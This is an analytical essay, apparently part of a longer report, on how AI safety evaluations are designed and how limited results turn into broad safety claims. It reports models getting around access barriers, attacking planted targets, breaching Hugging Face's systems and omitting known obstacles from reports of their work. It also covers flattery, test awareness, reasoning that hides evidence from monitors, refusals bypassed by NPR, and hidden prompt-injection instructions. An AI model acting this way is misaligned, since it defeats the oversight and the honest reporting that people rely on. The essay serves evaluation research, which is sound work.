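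To find cases that divide people, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from innocent to clearly harmful. They then selected mostly borderline versions. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A student, a nurse or someone in danger might ask that question.

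Some of the disagreement was related to raters' personal traits. On average, people with more experience of online toxicity and heavier users of social media gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. But these and other personal traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent with combinations of traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent.

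An evaluator who hopes to represent everyone by recruiting graders from each demographic group would capture only a small part of the disagreement, since people in the same group often judge differently. Such a panel is still fairer than one drawn from a single group. Some of the disagreement it misses may also be noise, because two graders with the same opinion can give different scores, such as 60 and 75.

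Evaluators often reduce graders' harm ratings to a majority label. Suppose 20 of 100 graders have suffered online harassment, and a prompt asks for insulting jokes about a classmate. Eighteen of those 20 call the prompt harmful, as do 30 of the other 80. With only 48 votes for "harmful", the prompt is labeled "harmless", even though 90 percent of the graders with relevant experience disagreed. A prompt that all 100 graders considered harmless would get the same label. Averaging can also hide disagreement, since the result is 50 whether all 100 graders choose 50 or half choose 10 and half choose 90.

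A majority may also undervalue whole kinds of harm. Controlling for the prompts' other features, Li and colleagues found higher ratings for prompts involving immediate dangers, such as self-harm or harm to children, and lower ratings for those involving psychological or social harm. Emotional reliance on a chatbot is a psychological harm, so a similar panel might rate it as minor.

Li and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's values, which is right for judging whether a joke is insulting. But a lethal dose remains lethal even if 60 out of 100 people think it's fine, so experts should decide questions of that kind. For contested values, evaluators can publish how opinions split and the rule they used to turn them into a label. Giving every group a veto would protect minorities from some harms, but it would also make models refuse many requests that most people, including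 most members of those groups, consider reasonable.

### Too many groups

The obvious objection to testing by group is that there are too many groups to test thoroughly. Even if each of the 14 facts in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles had only two possible values, there would be 16,384 different profiles. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test. Running 100 for each profile would take about 1.6 million conversations. Automated graders could grade them all, but human experts could check only a tiny fraction.

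Evaluators don't need all those combinations, because most of them don't change the right answer. The woman with the credit card debt needs different advice because her spare income is less than the interest she owes, and a man in her position would need the same advice. So evaluators can start from the ways an answer could go wrong and choose people for whom it would. Kempermann and colleagues recommend prioritizing highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations, and sort people by level of vulnerability rather than by identity.

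Sorting people by vulnerability makes the task manageable, but the definition of vulnerability contains a value judgment. Under the guidelines, a highly vulnerable person has several kinds of problem at once, so a wealthy, popular teenager with an eating disorder might not qualify, although a careless answer could do her great harm. Sorting this way can also hide discrimination, since a model might give worse advice to one ethnic group at every level of vulnerability. Evaluators who suspect this still have to compare the groups directly, as New York's hiring audits do.

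### Small samples

Dividing a test among many groups leaves few cases for each. If a model passes 90 of 100 cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With ten cases in each of ten groups, the margin for a group with the same pass rate is about 19 points, so a group could by chance look neglected or well protected. Anthropic recommends at least 1,000 items for simple tests with a single question and answer, which reduces the margin to about 2 points.

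OpenAI's August scores may have this problem. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between models in the under-18 tests, although the eating disorder score rose by 17 points. In an ordinary comparison of two proportions, a rise of that size would be significant with about 55 cases per model, so either the test was small or OpenAI used a stricter method. Readers could tell which if OpenAI published the number of cases beside each score.

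A small sample can still be convincing when the failure is large. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent's account received an alert. If each conversation account had an independent 50% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of getting no alerts from 12 accounts would be 1 in 4,096. The testers did get alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the result applies to new accounts, not to all teenagers.

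### Sensitive data

To compare groups, evaluators may need to know people's health, age, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Collecting this data creates risks, and people who fear discrimination have good reason to withhold it. Without this data, evaluators may use weak stand-ins, as the DWP did with nationality.

Invented profiles avoid much of this problem, because evaluators can test advice for a person with depression without holding anyone's medical records. Graders can also volunteer details about themselves, as the participants in *PLURIHARMS* did. But neither method shows how real people in a group talk to a chatbot or how many of them the chatbot harms. The profiles in *Safe for Whom?* were based on how professionals see their clients, who might describe themselves differently.

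Kempermann and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their conversations, though people who volunteer may not be typical. They also argue that the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines, could give researchers access to real conversations if it covered services like ChatGPT. A developer could reduce the privacy risk by running the comparison itself and releasing only totals for each group. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer's choice of groups, unless a third-party evaluator could ask for other groups.

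## Which conditions of use get tested

A test can cover the right harms, languages and people and still use the model in a way that the public doesn't. Researchers usually reach a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to it. Most people use an app or website, where the company adds instructions, filters and web search. The evaluator's choice between the API and the app or website can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in practice, as can the choice of several other settings.

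| Setting | A test can understate the danger if | A test can overstate the danger if |
|---|---|---|
| API or app | The app makes the model more flattering | The app adds protections that the API lacks |
| Safeguards | They are on, but a real attacker could get around them | They are off, but the public always has them |
| Length of conversation | Testers stop before the safeguards weaken | A simulated user keeps pushing after most people would stop |
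| Tools and internet | The model would pick up false information online | The model could have looked up what it got wrong |
| Use inside the company | Staff give the model more access than testers did | Testers assume malicious users, but only vetted staff have access |

### API or app

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems answered the same questions through the API and through the chat website. The researchers opened a new chat for each question, turned off memory, and turned off web search where they could. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

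Some differences were much larger. One benchmark describes a personal dispute and then retells it with right and wrong reversed, so a model that takes the user's side both times is flattering them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API, so an API test would have made the model on the website look much less sycophantic than it was. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant did better on the website (93.9 percent) than through the API (91.5 percent). It lost to GPT-5.4 Thinking through the API but beat it on the website.

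The researchers tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests. The average gap between website and API scores, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. They couldn't confirm that the website and the API ran exactly the same version of each model, so they can't say what caused the gap. Knowing the cause matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an API score reflects how the model behaves on the website.

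Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared longer conversations through the API and in ChatGPT, and found differences in both directions. They had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and graded the replies for flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but around six times as much or more through the API. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated how much OpenAI had improved ChatGPT.

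That study had only 56 conversations, and its human graders agreed only moderately, although the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found less hostility through the API than through the app, even though one might expect the app to have stricter limits. Evaluators can't safely assume that either the API or the app is the harsher test.

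Results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with August results from SpiralBench, the automated benchmark they had based their test on. In August, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour, such as challenging the user's claims. By October the ratio had roughly reversed.

### The voting-information test

Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on 63 close races. The testers copied common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent, the mistake could mislead a voter, for example into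 missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

NPR covered the study on November 2. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the testers had done part of their research through an API. The testers said they had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

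The dispute is about scope. In its reported reply, Anthropic doesn't deny that Claude gave the wrong answers, but questions whether voters using Claude's own website would have received them. The API answers are direct evidence about the model that a developer could build into a voting guide. To support a claim about Claude.ai, the testers also need to show that the website does no better, so their comparison matters a lot.

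Evaluators must also choose what to compare. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that Anthropic planned election banners drawing on Democracy Works, which supplies voting information. Suppose Claude gives the wrong registration deadline beneath a banner that links to the right one. A grader who compares only the text of the answers would count an error and miss the banner, even though the voter may still register on time.

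The testers have the stronger case so far, because they ran a comparison and Anthropic only raised a possibility. But the comparison was internal, and Gardner's summary doesn't identify which answers came through the API. According to the summary, the full methodology was due in November. The average gap that Wang and colleagues found doesn't resolve the dispute either, because they turned off web search for Claude, and questions about deadlines depend heavily on it. Anthropic could resolve it by putting the same questions to Claude.ai and publishing the answers.

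States United's *AI and Elections*, another study of voter questions, specified its test conditions: a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI on an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. Specifying them helped when the product changed. CyberScoop reported that between the study's two rounds, Google's AI switched from written summaries to links alone when answering election questions in private sessions.

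### How often people use a chatbot that way

NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts, four of the five had listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter. A test with one message per conversation would have recorded five refusals.

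OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations during one week in September.

That figure probably understates what happened in November. In the same September sample, about 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). On Election Day the share was more than 5 percent, roughly ten times as high (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026). People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, which NPR's test didn't include.

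How often people ask which candidate to vote for affects how many voters encounter a fault, but rarity doesn't excuse the fault. A company with a rule against recommending candidates has to apply it to the people who do ask.

### Safeguards on or off

A single safeguard can change a score a lot. In the Claude Fable 5.1 results described earlier, the instructions that Anthropic adds in its app cut the failure rate on single harmful requests from 5.33 percent to 0.47 percent. Applying the higher rate to the app would overstate its failure rate about elevenfold, and applying the lower rate to another company's product, built without those instructions, could understate that product's rate by as much.

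Apps can also filter a model's replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers, separate programs that block replies that break the rules, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. A test without the classifiers overstates how much rule-breaking content most users would see, while a test that assumes they always work understates it.

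An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities may have good reason to switch the safeguards off. If a model refuses to help with a cyber-attack, its low score doesn't show whether it could have helped. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report the number of results that refusals affected. Testers need a model that performs as well as it can if they want to find out what an attacker could achieve after defeating the safeguards. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to defeat requires leaving them on, in the form an attacker would face.

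The testers' budget also affects the results. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million in a cyber-attack exercise, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. A small budget can therefore lead testers to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. But OpenAI warns that testers with far more resources than any likely attacker can make a threat look more probable or severe than it is.

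### One product, several models

GPT-5 is an example of a product whose name covered several models. When OpenAI launched it in August 2025, a program called a router sent each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions took over once users reached their usage limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) focused mainly on the fast and reasoning models and put evaluations of the others in an appendix.

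Users couldn't work out the product's failure rate from the separate scores. On one set of jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5 percent of the time and the fast model 6.6 percent. The combined rate would have been about 6 percent if the router had sent nine in ten of those prompts to the fast model, and about 3.6 percent if it had sent half.

OpenAI also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that gave the reasoning model more computing power for each answer. It didn't repeat its safety tests in this setting, because it considered the ordinary reasoning model's results "strong proxies". That is plausible for refusals, since the underlying model was the same, but less convincing for dangerous capabilities, which extra computing power can increase. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 system card, argued that non-urgent tests under the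 Preparedness Framework should have used the pro setting.

The router was due to become a safeguard within weeks. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would use the router to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders could not test this at scale through the API.

### Long conversations

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

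At the time, OpenAI was already testing conversations as well as single messages. The GPT-5 card, published 19 days earlier, includes a set of "highly multiturn" conversations that resemble real use, though OpenAI didn't give their length in its description of the set. The company was still developing its tests for emotional dependency and distress, so it didn't yet have a benchmark it was ready to share for the kind of case it described in its statement.

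Simple tests can give results similar to those from real use. To measure sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI used prewritten messages that stayed the same whatever the model said. The fast model's sycophancy score was 64 percent lower than GPT-4o's. In an early trial with real users, sycophancy fell by a similar amount, 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones.

Fixed messages are less useful when the timing of a reply matters. In the ChatGPT conversations that Kirgis and colleagues graded, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o suggested it most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it most often near the end. GPT-4o would have done better on a five-turn test, even though a user who is getting worse needs the suggestion later.

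OpenAI has since added longer tests. Its *Update on mental health-related work* describes new methods that simulate extended conversations, and its October 2026 cards include the simulated mental health conversations described earlier.

OpenAI scores its simulated conversations by the share of replies that break no safety policy. This can make a serious problem look small. If 20 conversations each have 50 replies and only the last reply in each is dangerous, the model passes on 98 percent of replies, yet all 20 users receive dangerous advice. Publishing the share of conversations with at least one failure, and when the failure happened, would reveal the problem.

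Some risks develop across several conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that one message can look harmless when the longer pattern is worrying, and in May 2026 the company announced safety updates for such cases in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A test that starts every conversation with no history, as Kirgis and colleagues' did, can't show whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats makes a delusion worse.

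Long tests can exaggerate danger too. Kirgis and colleagues didn't check their simulated user against real conversations, and a program that never tires or changes the subject may draw out failures that few people would encounter. But such a test is meant to protect the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours about a delusion, so the rarity of these conversations is a weak reason to leave them out.

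### Tools and internet access

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5's reasoning model had a hallucination rate of 40 percent when it had no web access and had to answer from memory. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so this figure probably overstates the errors its users would see on similar questions. The figure is more relevant to developers, since many API requests don't use search.

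Web access also brings new errors. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found 869 chatbot answers that quoted the firm's polls, covering 15 of the 63 races in its study. Most of these answers cited websites that collect polls. An evaluator who turned off web access would probably have found none of these errors, because the firm only began publishing in June.

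Web pages and emails can also contain hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, for example by telling it to send out private data. OpenAI tested GPT-5's resistance to such instructions with web browsing and other tools. In a test without these tools, the model would never encounter the instructions, so a good score would not show how well it resists them.

### Use inside the company before release

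An AI company's staff often use a new model before the public can. They may give it access to the company's code and computers, let it work for hours, and remove filters that would hinder research. Tests of the public chatbot can't show how the model behaves with that access. But a test in which a stranger asks for help with a biological weapon can overstate the risk of internal use, since the company knows who its staff are and can monitor them.

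Internal use can harm outsiders, as when an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. But companies normally publish system cards when they release a model, and by then staff may have been using it for weeks or months. Other company documents partly cover this earlier use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant AI agents that only its staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the models the company had at the time, released or not.

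California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so the public may be unable to tell whether a company has assessed internal use, though the state can.

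The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It isn't obvious whether this exemption covers a model that staff have used for months to write the company's software. The code of practice asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development, but it mainly concerns models that they intend to sell or otherwise release.

### The case for testing the bare model

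Evaluators have good reason to test a model without the product around it, because a fixed setup makes scores comparable. METR, for example, uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of supporting programs for different models when it estimates how long a task each can complete. When it changed its tasks and software, it retested the models so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the test for progress in AI.

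Testing the bare model, without an app's instructions or filters, also comes closer to the worst case, because a company can change its instructions overnight and an attacker may find a way around its filters. One model can end up in thousands of products with different safeguards, too many for any developer to test individually. Finding a weakness in the model warns the companies behind all of these products, even if some have protections that prevent it from causing harm.

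If a bare model completes a dangerous task, the evaluator has shown that the model can do it and that any product built on the model needs some way to prevent this. The evaluator can also say which of two models does better under the same test conditions. But a failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, since it might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget. The score also doesn't measure how often an app built on the model fails.

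Claims about an app require tests of the app itself. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer an API that reproduces the chat product as closely as possible, so that outsiders could run large tests without copying messages by hand. Wang and colleagues have released a tool that automates tests of the chat websites, but they warn that companies' terms of service may restrict its use.

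## How a limited test becomes a general safety conclusion

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The claim is therefore only as sound as those evaluations. The new model could still be more dangerous than the old one in languages, for people or under conditions that nobody tested.

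### The arithmetic of an untested part

Imagine dividing all use of a model into combinations of a possible harm, a language, a kind of person and a condition of use. One combination might be bad medical advice, in Hindi, to older people using the phone app. Each combination has a share of real use, *s*, and a failure rate, *f*. The model's overall failure rate is:

R = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

A published failure rate averages only the combinations that somebody tested. Suppose the tested combinations make up 90 percent of use, model A fails 0.1 percent of the time in them, and its developer publishes that rate. If the model fails 5 percent of the time in the other 10 percent of use, its overall failure rate is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59 percent, nearly six times the published one.

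If nobody knows anything about the untested part, the failure rate there could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.09 to 10.09 percent. That range is ten percentage points wide because the untested part makes up ten percent of use.

Few people would expect a model to fail every time in the untested part, so the realistic range is smaller, but narrowing it requires an assumption. Anyone who quotes 0.1 percent as the failure rate of the whole model is assuming that untested uses fail as often as tested ones.

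The untested part can also reverse a comparison between two models:

| | Tested uses (90%) | Untested uses (10%) | Overall | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% | 5,900 |
| Model B | 0.3% | 1% | 0.37% | 3,700 |

Model B is safer overall, although the published rates make it look three times as dangerous as Model A. Model A would be safer only if its failure rate in the untested part were less than 1.8 percentage points above B's. A customer who sees only the published rates cannot check this.

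A limited test can lead to a general safety conclusion without anyone being dishonest. A developer that finds a problem in its tests will usually train the next model to avoid it. This makes the problem less common in the situations tested, but its rate in other situations may fall too or stay the same.

Even for risks that a benchmark covers, estimates of real use can change how those risks compare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) combined refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with estimates of how often people make each kind of request. The model failed to refuse 2.2 percent of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 4.9 percent of its hateful or toxic ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real conversations, so the estimated exposure was about 1 failure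 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate.

### Severity weights

By that count, hateful content is the bigger problem. Many people would disagree, because a bad answer about self-harm can contribute to a death. To account for this, an evaluator can give each kind of failure a severity weight, *w*, and add up *s* × *f* × *w* instead of *s* × *f*.

Suppose that in a million uses, model C gives 100 rude answers and recommends one dangerous dose of a drug. Model D gives 40 rude answers and recommends three dangerous doses. Model D has fewer failures, 43 against 101. If a rude answer has a weight of 1 and a dangerous dose a weight of *w*, C's total is 100 + *w* and D's is 40 + 3*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 30, so someone who thinks a dangerous dose is more than 30 times as bad as a rude answer should prefer C.

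Evidence can help evaluators choose a weight, for example by showing how many people follow such advice and what happens to them, but it can't determine how many insults are as bad as a poisoning. An evaluator who refuses to choose a weight and counts all failures equally has still set *w* to 1. Harms outside the test have a weight of zero in the score.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count every failure equally. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels with something firmer than the designers' own judgment or a language model's labels.

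Yu and colleagues published the weights they chose for a trial benchmark about teenagers' mental health. They took four levels of need from an existing clinical scale and, after consulting experts, weighted them 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the top level therefore counts as much as ten cases two levels below it. Other experts might choose different weights, but they can see which ones they disagree with.

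The trial also shows that chatbots with the same failure rate can differ in how much total harm they might cause. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the benchmark's standard in 12.5 percent of cases. But Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times as great because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing between the two chatbots should compare failure rates, while a health department deciding which company to call first should compare totals. The totals are rough because they depend on assumptions about how often teenagers use each product, and because the automated grader matched an expert exactly on only 77 percent of 30 sampled items.

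The choice of unit matters too, as it did when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Yu and colleagues start from GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6 percent on a test of copyright requests. They multiply it by estimates of how often people make such requests, how often an infringement leads to a lawsuit, how many queries a medium-sized platform handles and how much a court might award. The result is a liability of around $10,000 a year. This helps show a company that a tiny failure rate can be expensive. But the estimate covers only the company's losses, so it leaves out harm to authors who can't afford to sue.

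### Zero failures in 300 cases

Evaluators often report that a model didn't fail any test cases. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through 300 random cases without failing is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

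The limit applies only to the population the evaluator drew the cases from. If all 300 cases came from the tested 90 percent of use in the earlier example, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 10.9 percent.

Drawing cases at random from all use would solve that problem, but failures that affect small groups could still go unnoticed. Suppose 1 percent of use is in a language where the model fails 20 percent of the time. A random sample of 300 would contain about three cases in that language. If the model never fails in the other languages, the evaluator has a 55 percent chance of seeing no failures.

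Many safety tests don't use random cases. OpenAI built both its main set of harmful requests for GPT-6 Astra and its under-18 tests from unusually difficult conversations. A clean result on 300 cases like these would be more impressive than one on 300 ordinary messages. But the formula wouldn't give the failure rate in public use, because the cases aren't a random sample of what the public asks.

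Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and adding test cases won't fix this if the model treats those as tests too. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the company's graders linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the results look better or worse.

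### What was measured, and what it supports

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis, who writes for CSET, suggests reading safety evaluations the way scientists read one another's papers. Batalis recommends two questions from a graduate-school reading group: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support?

Many people could pick Vientiane as the capital of Laos from a list that also contained London, Paris and Rome, but fewer could name it without the list. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols may or may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. The two skills probably overlap, but a test of one isn't direct evidence of the other.

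An evaluation can be well designed and still not support a broader claim, and Batalis does not criticise the evaluations for this. No single evaluation has to answer every question about a model. Knowing what the evidence does not cover also helps researchers decide what to test next.

METR applied much the same standard to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models as part of its case about the risk from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. This doesn't show that Anthropic's conclusion is false.

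The gap between a concept and its test is common in published benchmarks. In a review by Yu and colleagues, 81 percent of benchmarks tested only for risks that their designers already knew about, using triggers chosen in advance. Sixty-eight percent relied on single exchanges, although many people have long conversations with chatbots. Only 38 percent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

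A designer first replaces a broad idea such as "safety" with a set of prompts, then replaces the model's answers with a number. Yu and colleagues call the result a proxy of a proxy. It is hard to know what a change in that number means. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, for instance, people don't necessarily suffer half as much harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

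They conclude that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a model is safe to deploy. Their counts depend on manual coding, so they say the の counts are a better guide to trends than to exact numbers. The counts also give obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, so they reflect how researchers design tests better than which tests are used for a typical release. Still, a company that relies on several benchmarks with the same gap won't fill it by averaging the scores.

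### How the wording changed for GPT-6 Astra

The announcements for GPT-6 Astra show how a broad claim can grow out of specific tests. In its system card, OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These are some of the results on whether the models stay within their instructions:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on planted targets during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% | Maximum reasoning effort, no cyber safeguards |
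| Attempts to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | Maximum reasoning effort, mostly low stakes, no system safeguards |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | No instructions on when to ask for approval |
| The same office work | 8.0% | 3.0% | With those instructions, which users get by default |

OpenAI ran the first test in response to the incident in which one of its models breached Hugging Face's systems. It gave the models extremely difficult or impossible hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test software. A well-behaved model should keep working on the assigned problem, however often it fails. Astra never attacked the planted targets, and it solved the assigned problems 1.3 percent of the time.

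The test involved only two planted services, and OpenAI writes that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every real-world boundary. OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations on September 9, six days after the launch, so some of its warnings may not have been in the card at launch.

On launch day OpenAI also published a shorter summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and an announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* quotes an interview that the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave after the launch. The claim about alignment changed along the way:

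| Where | Wording | Qualifiers kept | Qualifiers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the card's alignment section | "more aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | The model used for comparison and the kinds of tests | Failure rates and most test conditions |
| Safety overview | "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | The same comparison; one result comes from simulated internal tasks | The warning that internal results don't directly measure safety outside OpenAI |
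| Launch announcement | "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | In the description of the hacking test, the difficult tasks and lack of safeguards | In the opening line, any limit on which models OpenAI compared |
| Altman's interview | "most aligned model ever" | The comparison with OpenAI's own models | Every test condition, in the words quoted |

The biggest change is in the announcement's opening line. The tests above compare Astra only with other OpenAI models, so they can't show that it is the most aligned in the world. Further down, the announcement uses the narrower phrase "our most aligned model". Transformer also reported that Astra took malicious actions outside its permitted task in a simulated test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute noted, however, that the model often considered that the setting might not be real.

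The announcement illustrates the claim with the planted-target test, in which Astra scored zero. The announcement calls the test a difficult or impossible task, without mentioning hacking or planted targets, and gives Sol's failure rate as 48 percent. The card's figure of 55.4 percent is for maximum reasoning effort, which may explain the difference. If the announcement had used the warning test instead, readers would have learned that Astra still tried to get around a barrier in almost one case in five. Both results are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how much to trust the model.

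A qualifier can also disappear between two parts of the same summary. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to the card, the flags were based on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Two points later in the overview, OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better in tests that looked at its actions, and the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

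The narrower claim, that Astra is better aligned than Sol, has good support. Astra did better than Sol in tests covering several kinds of work, and OpenAI built some of the tests after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model to pass those. The size of the improvement is less certain. In the office tests, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was less than a fifth of Sol's without the approval instructions, but more than a third of Sol's with the instructions that users normally get.

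Journalists sometimes keep the conditions when they report a result. Fast Company Middle East included both "without production safeguards" and "according to the company" in its sentence on the planted-target result.

### Claims that keep their limits

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and wrote a summary that Anthropic included in the system card. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text. METR begins the summary by dating the observations to September 23 and explaining that it had API access and some information from Anthropic. It also refers readers to its later acceleration study for a fuller picture.

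METR then calls the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Quoting METR as saying that the model was simply much more capable would require leaving out "on verifiable tasks". The main evidence, which METR gives immediately below, is strong performance on one particular task, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR's next conclusion, about whether the model could fully automate AI research, begins with "We are uncertain".

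A company can do this in its headline points too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers two new models. Its opening summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes several unflattering results. OpenAI reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. It also found that their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

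Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly, but he is less impressed by its statement that the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and he expects test results to become more misleading over time. If he is right, alignment could have declined even though the scores stayed about the same. OpenAI did list the increased test awareness among its main points, so readers can raise this objection themselves.

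### When a narrow result is enough

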